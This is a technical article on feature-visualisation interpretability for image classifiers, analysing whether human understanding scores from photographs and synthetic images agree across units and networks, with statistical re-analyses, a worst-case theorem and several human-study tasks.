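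The calculation assumes that people recognise a meaning whenever it is present. But someone looking for a single theme in seven clocks and two cauliflowers may find none and lose confidence in the obvious answer. Nine clean synthetic clocks could then lead to more correct answers, because most query images show clocks. Photographs may also systematically omit a meaning that activates the unit slightly less than the others do. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating query images ranked just below the references, where such a meaning might first appear.

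### Patterns that synthesis loses

Some features are simple but come out badly in synthetic images, which should lower only the synthetic score. The clearest example is the GoogLeNet layer 3a unit for horizontal and vertical stripes, but the measured difference was tiny, with eight correct answers from photographs and seven from synthetic images.

In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, synthetic images did not work better in early layers, where features are simple, than in later ones, although the researchers had expected them to. The lowest and highest layers tested, 3a and 5b, both seemed slightly harder than the rest under either method.

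All of these causes were inferred from looking at pictures after the results were known, and their relative importance is uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two more general ideas on their larger dataset. They expected units to be clearer if their activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or if they respond to few images. Neither property was reliably related to a unit's score.

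### Different routes through the network

A synthetic image might also activate a unit through paths in the network that photographs seldom activate. If so, the image could be clear but reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens for units in GoogLeNet's final layer.

They chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared them with ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. To compare two images, they calculated the Spearman correlation between all the values each image produced in a layer, and they repeated this for 138 layers and sublayers. The largest contains 802,816 values, and comparing every pair of photographs across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs from the ten classes.

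Two baselines make the correlations easier to interpret. One is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, and the other is the average similarity between photographs of different classes:

normalised similarity = (photograph and synthetic image of the same class − photographs of different classes) ÷ (photographs of the same class − photographs of different classes)

A value of 1 means a layer responds to the synthetic cat as it does to another photograph of a cat. A value of 0 means the synthetic cat resembles cat photographs no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. Values were near 0 in the first two thirds of the network, and two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

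Differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in fine texture. The low values are more troubling in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would give low values by recalculating the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but differs enough to reduce the accuracy of standard networks by about 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although synthetic images may differ from the training photographs much more than NINCO does.

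*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) found something similar in a different kind of model, which converts images into lists of numbers so that related images get similar lists. A few optimised marks on a white background were enough to make an image score as highly similar to a target. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. If the marks were simply a faint version of the photograph, the similarity would probably change more smoothly.

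Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the separate routes may explain why people predict better from photographs than from synthetic images. This could plausibly explain the average difference, but it would explain disagreement about individual units only if the routes differed more for some units than for others. The published curves average over classes, so they don't show whether this is the case. Calculating the similarity for each of the 84 GoogLeNet units in the 2023 study would show whether low values go with unusually low synthetic scores.

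High similarity would not guarantee a good explanation. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the test but still mislead people about what the unit responds to.

### What the extremes reveal about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much any synthetic image can help someone predict a unit's activation. They treat the unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation shows the images with the lowest and highest activations and gives both values. A "decoder" is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses this information to predict the activation for every other image.

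Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations can never be wrong by more than

(highest activation − lowest activation) ÷ 2

The theorem implies that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every decoder, there is another function with exactly the same visualisation for which the decoder's largest error is at least this big.

The proof is easy to follow if an "image" is a single brightness value between 0 and 1. Suppose the lowest activation, 0, occurs at a brightness of .2 and the highest, 1, at .8. Function A stays at 0 until .5 and then climbs to 1 at .8. Function B climbs from 0 at .2 to 1 at .5 and stays there. Both functions have the same visualisation, so a decoder has to make the same prediction for both. But at a brightness of .5, A is 0 and B is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least .5 for one of them. The decoder can't even determine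 whether the activation at .5 is closer to the lowest or the highest value.

Knowing that f is part of a trained network doesn't help, because neural networks can represent both functions. Knowing that f only rises or only falls doesn't help either. For convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, the guaranteed error is half as large but doesn't disappear. A known limit on how steeply the function can change helps only if the limit is low enough. Of the function types in the study, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input can always be predicted exactly.

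### Why people still do better than chance

The theorem is compatible with the experiments in which people predicted a unit's behaviour from synthetic images and were right well over half the time, because it concerns the worst case. For a unit that people read correctly, it guarantees that they would misread some other function with the same visualisation. It doesn't establish how often training produces such a function. People's assumptions about pictures may suit most of the units that networks learn, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether the training data or the training procedure makes this likely.

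The forced-choice task is also much easier than the task in the theorem, because participants only have to choose between two photographs from opposite ends of the ranking, not predict the activation of an arbitrary image. In the brightness example, a person could correctly tell .25 from .75 for both A and B and still know nothing about .5. The human results are consistent with this. When Zimmermann and colleagues took query images from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance.

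Geirhos and colleagues suggest that an observer who does well on one function must do worse than chance on its counterpart. This goes a little further than the theorem, which guarantees only a large error on at least one image.

The theorem doesn't explain why photographs and synthetic images disagree, because the same reasoning applies to photographs. Two functions can share their five or ten strongest photographs and behave very differently on the rest. The theorem does suggest that simpler units should be easier to understand from synthetic images. Human scores had a correlation of −.36 with early turning in the optimisation path, which supports this, but only .02 with a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately build networks that have misleading synthetic images but behave almost normally on photographs.

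### Diagnosing a unit with conflicting scores

A unit's two scores can differ by chance. With 30 answers under each method, the difference has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the units worth examining are those whose difference is more than about 22 points from the network's average difference. About four of 84 units would pass this threshold by chance, so it is worth collecting new answers for the selected units before trying to explain their differences.

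The wrong answers may suggest a cause, and a researcher can check in the IMI dataset whether they are concentrated in particular trials. If people fail whenever the query image shows a cauliflower, the reference images probably omit something the unit responds to. Errors spread evenly over the trials suggest that the pictures are hard to interpret in general.

The layer before the unit provides a more objective test. Each earlier unit makes a contribution that is easy to calculate:

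contribution = weight of the connection × activation of the earlier unit

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) calculates these contributions for the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, then groups regions with similar patterns of contributions, using a clustering method that determines the number of groups from the data. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should produce three groups, because different earlier units detect each of them. Hesse and colleagues make a similar comparison between classes of photographs. For the clock and cauliflower unit, the average patterns had a cosine similarity of .47, just below the .5 threshold they chose for calling a unit polysemantic.

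A researcher could extend this test by calculating the contributions for the synthetic images too and comparing them with the groups:

| Groups among the photographs | Position of the synthetic images | Likely cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Several | All in one group | Synthetic images omit a meaning |
| Several | Between the groups | Synthetic images blend the meanings |
| One | Far from the group | Synthetic images activate the unit by another route |
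| One | Inside the group | One set of pictures is hard to read, although both activate the unit in the same way |

The groups don't prove that a unit has separate meanings. A unit might detect left-facing dogs' heads through some earlier units and right-facing ones through others, and a person would call that one concept. The choice of photographs also limits which meanings the researcher can find. In the last row of the table, the researcher can't identify the problem from the contributions and has to look at the pictures. If the natural score is the low one, editing the photographs may help. For example, removing the sky from a picture of a bird shows whether the sky affects the unit's activation.

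Researchers can test the diagnosis for a polysemantic unit by splitting the unit. Hesse and colleagues divide its incoming connections between two new units, one for each meaning, and add a third that corrects for connections they share, so that the network's output stays the same. Across the polysemantic units they found in that layer of ResNet-50, the first new unit reached on average 114% of the original activation on photographs with its own meaning and −9% on photographs with the other. The corresponding averages for the second new unit were 125% and −21%. Splitting the clock and cauliflower unit also separated the two meanings more clearly in the synthetic images, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image. If people score badly with synthetic images of the original unit but well with those of each new unit, the mixture of meanings probably made the original unclear.

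## Why agreement differs between models

The seven correlations between natural and synthetic scores range from .11 for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 to .46 for WideResNet-50. Each correlation comes from only 84 units, so the values would differ somewhat even if the true agreement were identical in every network. The higher correlation for WideResNet-50 may therefore not reflect anything specific to that network.

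### A test for equal correlations

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the networks' average scores with one another but tested the correlations only against zero. The following test is not in their study and uses only the published correlations and the number of units. It starts from the Fisher-transformed correlations, zᵢ, which all have about the same sampling error, and calculates

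Q = (n − 3) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

where n is 84 and z̄ is the mean of the seven values. If the true correlations are equal, Q is 6 on average, one less than the number of networks (its degrees of freedom).

1. The transformed correlations are .497, .388, .321, .277, .182, .110 and .110, with a mean of .269.
2. Their squared distances from the mean sum to .127.
3. Q is therefore 81 × .127 ≈ 10.3, or 9.7 with the 1.06 adjustment for Spearman correlation.
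4. Equal correlations would produce a Q at least this large about 11% of the time for 10.3 and 14% for 9.7.

This is weak evidence that agreement differs between the networks, but it doesn't show that agreement is the same, because the test would miss many real differences. If the true transformed correlations varied between networks with a standard deviation of .10, so that typical networks had correlations from about .17 to .35, a study of this size would detect the variation only about 30% of the time.

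The seven transformed values have a variance of .021, and sampling error accounts for about .013 of it. The remaining .008 corresponds to a standard deviation of .09 among the true values. However, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0 to about .30, so the data fit both identical agreement across models and very large differences.

If agreement is the same in all seven networks, the pooled correlation of .26 is the best estimate of it. If agreement differs between them, .26 estimates the average for networks of this kind, and the interval widens from .18–.34 to about .13–.38.

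Comparing only the highest and lowest correlations, .46 and .11, gives a p-value of about .02. This p-value needs correcting because the pair stands out only as the most extreme of the 21 pairs that seven networks form. Multiplying by 21, the simplest correction, raises the p-value to about .35.

So the explanations below may be explaining very little. They are still worth checking, because several make predictions that the existing data can test.

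### Scores with little spread

A network whose true synthetic scores vary less has a lower noise ceiling. This effect, known as restricted range, could make agreement look weaker in some networks than in others.

Suppose the true correlation between natural and synthetic scores is .50 in two networks, but the true synthetic scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. With 30 answers per unit and a reliability of .76 for the natural scores, the expected observed correlations are about .35 and .22. Restricted range could therefore produce a sizeable part of the published differences.

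Differences in the networks' average scores with natural exemplars can't explain much of the variation in agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues charted these averages without listing the numbers, but they describe all nine networks as scoring about 80%, and most differences between networks weren't significant.

Average scores are lower and closer to guessing with synthetic images than with natural exemplars. In a chart from the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the seven convolutional networks have average scores between roughly 55% and 75% with synthetic images. The robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet, so these two networks had the clearest synthetic images.

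The average quality of the synthetic images doesn't alone explain why agreement differs between models. If low synthetic averages were lowering the correlations, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, which have the clearest synthetic images, should have the highest agreement. GoogLeNet's correlation is .37, the second highest, but the robust ResNet-50's is only .27. WideResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, whose synthetic images people understood significantly less well, have correlations of .46 and .31. The average correlation is about .32 for the two networks with the clearest synthetic images and .24 for the other five, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .35).

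A fair test of restricted range would compare the standard deviation of the true scores within each network rather than the averages, because a network with a low average can still have a wide spread. If half of a network's units score 75% with synthetic images and the other half score 45% because their images mislead people, the average is only 60%, but the units are easy to rank. Anyone can estimate the standard deviation from the individual answers in *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*. If ResNet-50's synthetic scores vary much less than WideResNet-50's, restricted range would be the most likely reason for the largest gap in the data.

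### A recipe made for GoogLeNet

Researchers tuned the 2017 recipe to GoogLeNet, so it may work less well on other networks, even with a diversity weight chosen for each unit. If so, it could produce poor synthetic images of units that are clear from photographs, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the units.

GoogLeNet's high synthetic scores and its correlation of .37 fit this explanation. But in the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues compared 835 networks with their automated score, using photographs to explain the units, and GoogLeNet came first. The recipe played no part in that comparison, so GoogLeNet's units may just be easier to understand. WideResNet-50 also counts against this explanation, since it has the highest agreement and nobody designed the recipe for it.

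Zimmermann and colleagues also sampled GoogLeNet's units differently, drawing them only from the last layers of its modules to match earlier experiments. In the other convolutional networks, they drew units from convolutional layers, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a block's input past its calculations). Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than normalisation layers in the 2024 automated comparison, so the choice of layers could explain part of the difference between GoogLeNet and the rest.

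A direct test would be to generate new synthetic images for the same units with another method, such as MACO, and collect new answers. If agreement rose in DenseNet-201 and ResNet-50 but stayed the same in GoogLeNet, the original method was probably the problem.

### Robust training

Training a network to resist adversarial examples should reduce the number of meaningless patterns that sharply raise a unit's activation, so gradient ascent should produce more coherent images.

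The results support this for average scores. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did substantially better with synthetic images for the robust ResNet-50 than with those for the ordinary one.

The effect of robust training on agreement is less clear. The correlation is higher in the robust network (.27) than in the ordinary one (.11), as expected, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p ≈ .30). Better images also may not improve agreement. If robust training raised every unit's synthetic score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, so agreement would too. Agreement rises only if the units that gain most were already clear from photographs but had poor synthetic images.

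A researcher could check this by comparing the two networks. If adversarial patterns make the synthetic images of otherwise clear units hard to interpret in the ordinary ResNet-50, the robust network should have fewer units with a high natural score and a synthetic score near 50%, and this group should shrink more than any other.

### Pre-training and the depth of a layer

CLIP ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 both have a correlation of .11, although their training sets differ greatly in size, so there is no evidence here that large-scale pre-training changes agreement. However, the uncertainty is large enough that a true difference of .3 in either direction would be hard to rule out.

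Pre-training may still change which layers people understand. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the natural scores of the tested units in each layer and calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and layer position. A positive correlation means later layers tend to be easier to understand.

| Network | Correlation between natural score and layer depth |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | .64 (p < .001) |
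| CLIP ResNet-50 | .39 (p < .01) |
| GoogLeNet | .28 |
| ViT | .26 |
| DenseNet-201 | .17 |
| ResNet-50 | .16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | .09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −.09 |
| WideResNet-50 | −.16 |

Only the two CLIP networks have significant correlations. The study concludes that large-scale pre-training might make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones. But two correlations don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. Even if all 84 units came from different layers, the difference between .39 for CLIP ResNet-50 and .16 for ResNet-50 would have a p-value of about .12. The difference between the two transformers has about the same p-value, counting 24 feedforward layers in each. The CLIP network has the higher correlation in both pairs, which makes the conclusion plausible but not firm.

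Zimmermann and colleagues later used automated scores for every unit in 835 networks and found that, across most types of layer, average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. A general rise with depth is therefore not peculiar to CLIP, and samples of 84 units may have been too small to reveal it in other models. Colin and colleagues studied only the last representation in each network, where one might expect CLIP to do well, but people found the CLIP transformer's features harder to understand than those of a supervised transformer of the same size. Those features came from sparse autoencoders and were explained with several kinds of picture at once, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one from 2023.

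A trend with depth affects agreement because the correlation pools units from all layers. If both scores rise with depth, the trend itself creates some agreement. If one rises while the other falls, it hides some. The correlation that remains among units at the same depth is approximately

(r_NS − r_ND × r_SD) ÷ √((1 − r_ND²) × (1 − r_SD²))

Here r_NS is the correlation between the natural and synthetic scores, and r_ND and r_SD are their correlations with depth. For CLIP ResNet-50, r_NS is .11. Suppose r_ND is .30 for single units. If the synthetic scores fall with depth, with an r_SD of −.30, the correlation controlling for depth is (.11 + .09) ÷ .91 ≈ .22, twice the published value. If they rise with depth instead, with an r_SD of .30, it is (.11 − .09) ÷ .91 ≈ .02, which means the two methods hardly agree.

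The study reports depth correlations only for natural scores, so it isn't known which case applies. Across the seven convolutional networks, those whose natural scores rise more with depth tend to have lower agreement, with a rank correlation of about −.56. This is not significant, because with only seven networks a rank correlation has to reach about .79 in either direction. Repeating the depth analysis with the synthetic answers in the IMI dataset would be more informative and would require no new experiments.

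### Size and width

The number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a network doesn't seem to matter much for agreement. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million, yet their correlations are .37 and .31.

Width is a better candidate, because the two networks with the most extreme correlations differ mainly in width. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that a larger network might have enough units for each feature to have its own, which would make the units less ambiguous. In the 2024 automated analysis, wider convolutional and linear layers had higher average scores, which offers some support for this idea, although width may be correlated with other properties such as depth.

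WideResNet-50's agreement of .46 does not seem to come from having less ambiguous units. Such units could improve agreement because photographs and synthetic images would both show the same single meaning, but WideResNet-50's units should then be clearer on average than ResNet-50's. In the automated comparison, ResNet-50 scores slightly higher when the explanations are photographs.

The statistical evidence for an effect of width is a little stronger than the correction for 21 pairs suggests. The 2023 study was designed to allow comparisons by width, depth, robust training and pre-training, and four of its networks, including the wider WideResNet-50, each differ from ResNet-50 in one of these ways. Correcting for only these four comparisons gives a p-value of about .07 for width. Even this correction is somewhat generous, because the comparisons were planned for average scores rather than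 agreement.

### Networks with more unclear units

Networks also differ in how polysemantic their units are. Colin and colleagues report that the effect of superposition varied across the convolutional networks in their 2024 experiments, so testing single units could hide real differences between networks.

Having more polysemantic units may lower a network's agreement, because photographs can show several meanings where synthetic images show one. It can also make agreement appear higher, because units with hopelessly mixed meanings will be unclear with both kinds of picture and rank near the bottom of both lists.

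A hypothetical network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 15% of its units are unclear and average 55% correct with photographs and 52% with synthetic images, while the other units average 88% and 67%. Within each group, the natural scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the synthetic scores 13, and the two sets of scores are unrelated. The rank correlation across all units would still be about .22, entirely because the unclear units tend to score lower with both methods. If only 5% of the units were unclear, the correlation would be about .08.

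In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best units had similar automated scores in almost all networks, so most of the differences between network averages came from the worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two clusters, one just above chance.

Results from the seven convolutional networks don't support the idea that unclear units drive the published correlations. If they did, networks with lower natural averages should tend to have higher agreement, but the rank correlation between automated average and agreement is only about −.09. ConvNeXt-B fits the expected pattern, with the lowest automated average and the third-highest correlation. ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 also fit, with high averages and the lowest correlations. GoogLeNet doesn't, because it has the highest average and the second-highest correlation.

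What makes a unit clear from photographs may differ between networks. In their 2023 data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable overall link between a unit's natural score and how few images it responds to. However, the correlation between the natural score and the share of images on which a unit's whole activation map stayed at or below zero was .40 in CLIP ResNet-50, .34 in DenseNet-201 and .29 in the robust ResNet-50, all significant. It was between −.10 and .13 in the other four convolutional networks. If responding to few images makes a unit clearer from photographs but not from synthetic images, it would lower agreement. CLIP ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 fit this explanation because both have low agreement, but ResNet-50 has equally low agreement with a correlation of only .07. The study examined three activation properties, so some of the variation between networks may be due to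 chance.

A better test would count the polysemantic units in each network from their incoming connections, then recalculate agreement without them. If the correlations for WideResNet-50 and GoogLeNet fell towards .11, that would mean a shared group of unclear units had produced much of their agreement. If the correlations for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 rose, polysemantic units had probably been lowering the agreement between their two rankings.

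### Comparisons that would separate the causes

No pair in the 2023 study completely isolates one cause, though some come close. The p-values in this table come from comparing the published correlations and are not corrected for multiple tests.

| Possible cause | Closest existing pair | Difference in correlation | A better comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | WideResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | .35 (p ≈ .02) | ResNets of several widths with identical training |
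| Robust training | Robust and ordinary ResNet-50 | .16 (p ≈ .30) | ResNet-50s trained against increasingly strong alterations |
| Large-scale pre-training | CLIP ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | .00 | One architecture and training task with 1, 20 and 400 million images |
| Image recipe | None | – | The same units with two or more synthetic methods |
| Restricted range | None | – | The same networks, each corrected for its own reliability |
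| Polysemantic units | None | – | One network before and after splitting its polysemantic units |

Comparing a single pair of models can mislead when they differ in more than one way. CLIP ResNet-50 was trained on more images than ResNet-50, but it was also trained to match pictures with captions instead of predicting labels. If the larger dataset improved agreement and the different task reduced it, the two effects could cancel and leave both models with the same agreement, .11.

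A comparison should also include several training runs of each network. Two ResNet-50s that start from different random weights will learn somewhat different units, and the agreement between exemplars and visualisations may differ for that reason alone. The published data contain only one network of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of width in WideResNet-50 from chance differences between training runs.

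Such comparisons need many more units than the original study had. A researcher would need about 630 units in each network to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of .35 from one of .20. With 30 answers per unit for each of the two methods, that is 37,800 answers per network, or about $4,700 at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet. A study of three network widths, with three training runs each, would cost around $42,000. If the runs of each width were similar, they could be pooled, and each run would need fewer units.

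## Checking the result with other human tasks

All seven correlations between natural and synthetic scores come from one version of one task, in which people choose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation ranking. A different test of understanding might rank the units differently under either method, and so change how well the methods agree.

### Harder query photographs

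In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues made the forced-choice task harder for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 by using less extreme query images, while still taking the reference images from the extremes. They took the strongly activating queries from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations (medium), the 95th (hard) or the 85th (very hard), and moved the weakly activating queries towards the middle of the activation range in the same way. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 activate a unit more strongly than a query at the 99th percentile.

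Even the medium task lowered accuracy sharply with natural exemplars. With synthetic images, scores were already fairly low and fell close to the guessing level of 50%, so the experimenters did not try these images on the hard task. Units can hardly be ranked by scores this close to 50%, because if every unit's true score were 50%, the order of the measured scores would be random. The agreement found in 2023 therefore applies only to how people handle a unit's most extreme photographs.

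The harder task would be unfair if a unit had a separate group of photographs at the top of its ranking, because the references would then show one kind of behaviour and the queries another. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units and found a single peak of activations that tapers off smoothly. This is some evidence that the task is fair, but it is not decisive, because the harder experiments used other networks and a polysemantic unit can also have a smooth distribution, for instance if cat faces activate it slightly more than car fronts do.

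The experiment also gives an idea of how well the ranking of units from natural exemplars holds when the task changes. Nearly every unit's score fell in the harder task, but the size of the fall was not strongly correlated with the easy score, and units that people understood well in the easy task were not necessarily understood well in the harder one. A correlation of 1 between natural and synthetic scores is therefore too strict a standard, since even two sets of natural scores disagree when the queries change.

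The correlation between easy and harder scores would be a better yardstick. The study doesn't report it, but a rough estimate is possible from the falls:

correlation = (SD of easy scores − r × SD of falls) ÷ SD of harder scores

Here SD is the standard deviation across units, and r is the correlation between a unit's easy score and its fall. Suppose the easy scores and the falls each have an SD of 15 points. The correlation between the easy scores and the scores after the fall is then .71 if r is 0, .59 if r is .3 and .50 if r is .5. So falls that are uncorrelated with the easy scores still preserve much of the ranking.

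ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 have the lowest agreement between natural and synthetic scores of all the networks, at .11 each. On these assumptions, switching to synthetic images changes the ranking far more than switching to harder queries does. But if the falls had a standard deviation of 20 points and r were .3, the yardstick would drop to .43. The yardstick is also somewhat generous, because the easy and harder tasks shared their reference images.

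Anyone can calculate the actual correlation from the IMI dataset. Because of an oversight, however, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment are the same at every difficulty level. With 63 units, a correlation of .60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .41 to .74.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

A person can pick the right photograph without knowing which part of it activates the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested for this knowledge in their 2021 study. They reasoned that someone who understands what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of an image is hidden. Synthetic images should help people make this prediction, since their supposed advantage is that they isolate causes.

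Each trial starts with a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit. The experimenters make two copies and cover part of each with a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square's sides are 40% as long as the image's, so it hides 16% of the area. They place it where it leaves the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other, and the participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more. If the feather unit's photograph shows a parrot on a branch, one copy might hide the wing and the other some leaves, and the copy with the hidden leaves is correct.

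The study had 323 crowd workers, and its analysis included 50 from each of five groups. The groups saw different reference images, all strongly activating.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine natural exemplars | 66–67% |
| Five natural exemplars and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
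| None | 60% |

The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images instead of 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. In the forced-choice task, similar crowd workers had scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, so the large advantage of photographs in that task did not appear in this one. The margins of error are still consistent with a difference of about 5 points in either direction.

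One reason may be that no explanation can help much with the occlusion task. Two of the experimenters took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. Simple rules that ignore the references also did well. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area. When three of the experimenters identified the main object and settled differences by majority vote, the first rule scored 70%, higher than any group of crowd workers did.

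The mixed group offers a weak test of whether the methods suit different units. If they did, people with both kinds of picture could rely on the clearer one for each unit. If the two scores were unrelated across units and each had a standard deviation of 7 points, always using the better explanation would raise the average by about 4 points. The mixed group showed no such gain, but its margin of error is about as large as that gain, and it saw fewer pictures of each kind.

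### Consistency between people and between units

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often two people gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. The highest average was .40, which means two people gave the same answer in about 70% of trials, when chance alone gives 50%. Some of this agreement arises because people are right more often than not. Two people who are each right 67% of the time, on trials of equal difficulty, would have a kappa of about .12. A higher kappa suggests they find the same trials easy or are misled by the same things.

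People who saw unmodified photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images, gave more similar answers than the other groups. Participants in the synthetic group were relatively inconsistent with one another, although their average accuracy was just as high. The experimenters suggest that people take more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar. The simple rule that best matched people's choices used a model of where people look to keep the more eye-catching region visible.

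Kappa compares answers to single trials, so it doesn't show whether the two methods rank units in the same order. The scores for individual units are better evidence of that. The study tested 18 units, with 50 answers per unit in each group. Accuracy ranged across units from clearly below chance to very high, but the five groups had similar scores for most units.

Much of the similarity must come from the query images, because one of the five groups saw no references at all. The result therefore doesn't establish that agreement is much better than in the 2023 data. Some units have easier trials. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, which doesn't depend on the references. If scores without references had a standard deviation of 12 points across units, and each method added an unrelated gain with a standard deviation of 5, natural and synthetic scores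 would correlate at about .85 even though the two explanations helped with different units.

A fairer comparison would correlate the two methods' gains over the group without references. Each method needs its own baseline answers, because an unusually low shared baseline would make both gains look large. Giving each method half of the baseline answers avoids this, but each gain then has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with an average gain of 7. With only 18 units, the occlusion data aren't enough to determine whether the methods agree.

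### The human study of MACO

Fel and colleagues used a similar occlusion task in 2023 to compare MACO with the 2017 recipe for synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* appears to describe the same experiment. They recruited 191 people and analysed 174, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Participants saw images from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or none of these. No group saw natural exemplars, so there are no natural scores to compare with the synthetic ones.

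The units were 19 output classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in each of three networks, and every participant judged all 57. In a pilot with 42 people, those without any pictures were right 83% of the time, because the patch that left the activation highest often covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch onto another object or a different part of the same object.

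They analysed the results as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Compared with no pictures, MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. The older recipe raised them by about 0.26, which was not significant. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time with masked MACO images, 79% with unmasked ones and 66% with the older recipe. MACO was also significantly better than the older recipe, with or without the mask.

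The result strengthens the suspicion that the 2017 recipe, used for all the synthetic images in the 2023 agreement data, makes some units look less interpretable than they are. The existing answers from the MACO study could also show whether a better recipe changes which units score well, because each class in each network received roughly 43 answers per group. Correlating the scores from the two recipes within a network would show how well two synthetic methods agree. If they agreed no better than photographs and synthetic images do, the difference between natural and synthetic images would matter less than it seems.

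Adding natural exemplars to this experiment would not help much. The strongest photographs for the peacock output mostly show peacocks, so they would reveal the class to participants. The user study for *VITAL* has the same limitation. In one part, participants labelled a synthetic image of a class in their own words, and a language model measured how close their labels were to the true class. For the 5% of *VITAL* images with the poorest labels, similarity was still around .5, compared with about .25 for the other methods. The task works well with synthetic images alone, but a fair comparison with photographs requires units inside the network, whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

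### Pointing at a feature and describing it

In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used two tasks in which participants cannot answer by ruling out a second image. In one, participants click where they think a feature appears in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence. The study tested sparse autoencoder features from the last representation of six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

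To score a click, the experimenters need to know where the feature really is. They use RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes, to produce a heatmap. If p is the share of the heatmap with values no higher than at the clicked point, and m is the same share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

s = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is below m  
s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

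A click on the hottest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average heat scores 0.5. The formula adjusts for how spread out a feature is. In a diffuse heatmap, the mean might lie at the 50th percentile, so a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.90. If the feature is confined to a small spot, the few hot pixels pull the mean up, perhaps to the 80th percentile, and the same click scores 0.75.

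Colin and colleagues describe this as fixing chance at 0.5, but 0.5 is the score for a click on a point of average activation, not for random clicking. Clicks spread evenly over the image score 0.75 − m ÷ 2 on average, which is 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. People don't click at random either. The study has no group that clicked without an explanation, and the occlusion experiment suggests that habitually clicking the main object could raise scores considerably.

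The experimenters score descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches close-up crops of the nine photographs, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Similarity is how alike different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table lists the median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Similarity of descriptions |
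|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | .273 | .519 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | .274 | .493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | .266 | .440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | .260 | .458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | .253 | .443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | .259 | .433 |

The tasks rank the models in much the same order. Pointing scores correlate at .84 with plausibility and .82 with similarity. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure a stable property of the models, and suggest that either task may be enough on its own.

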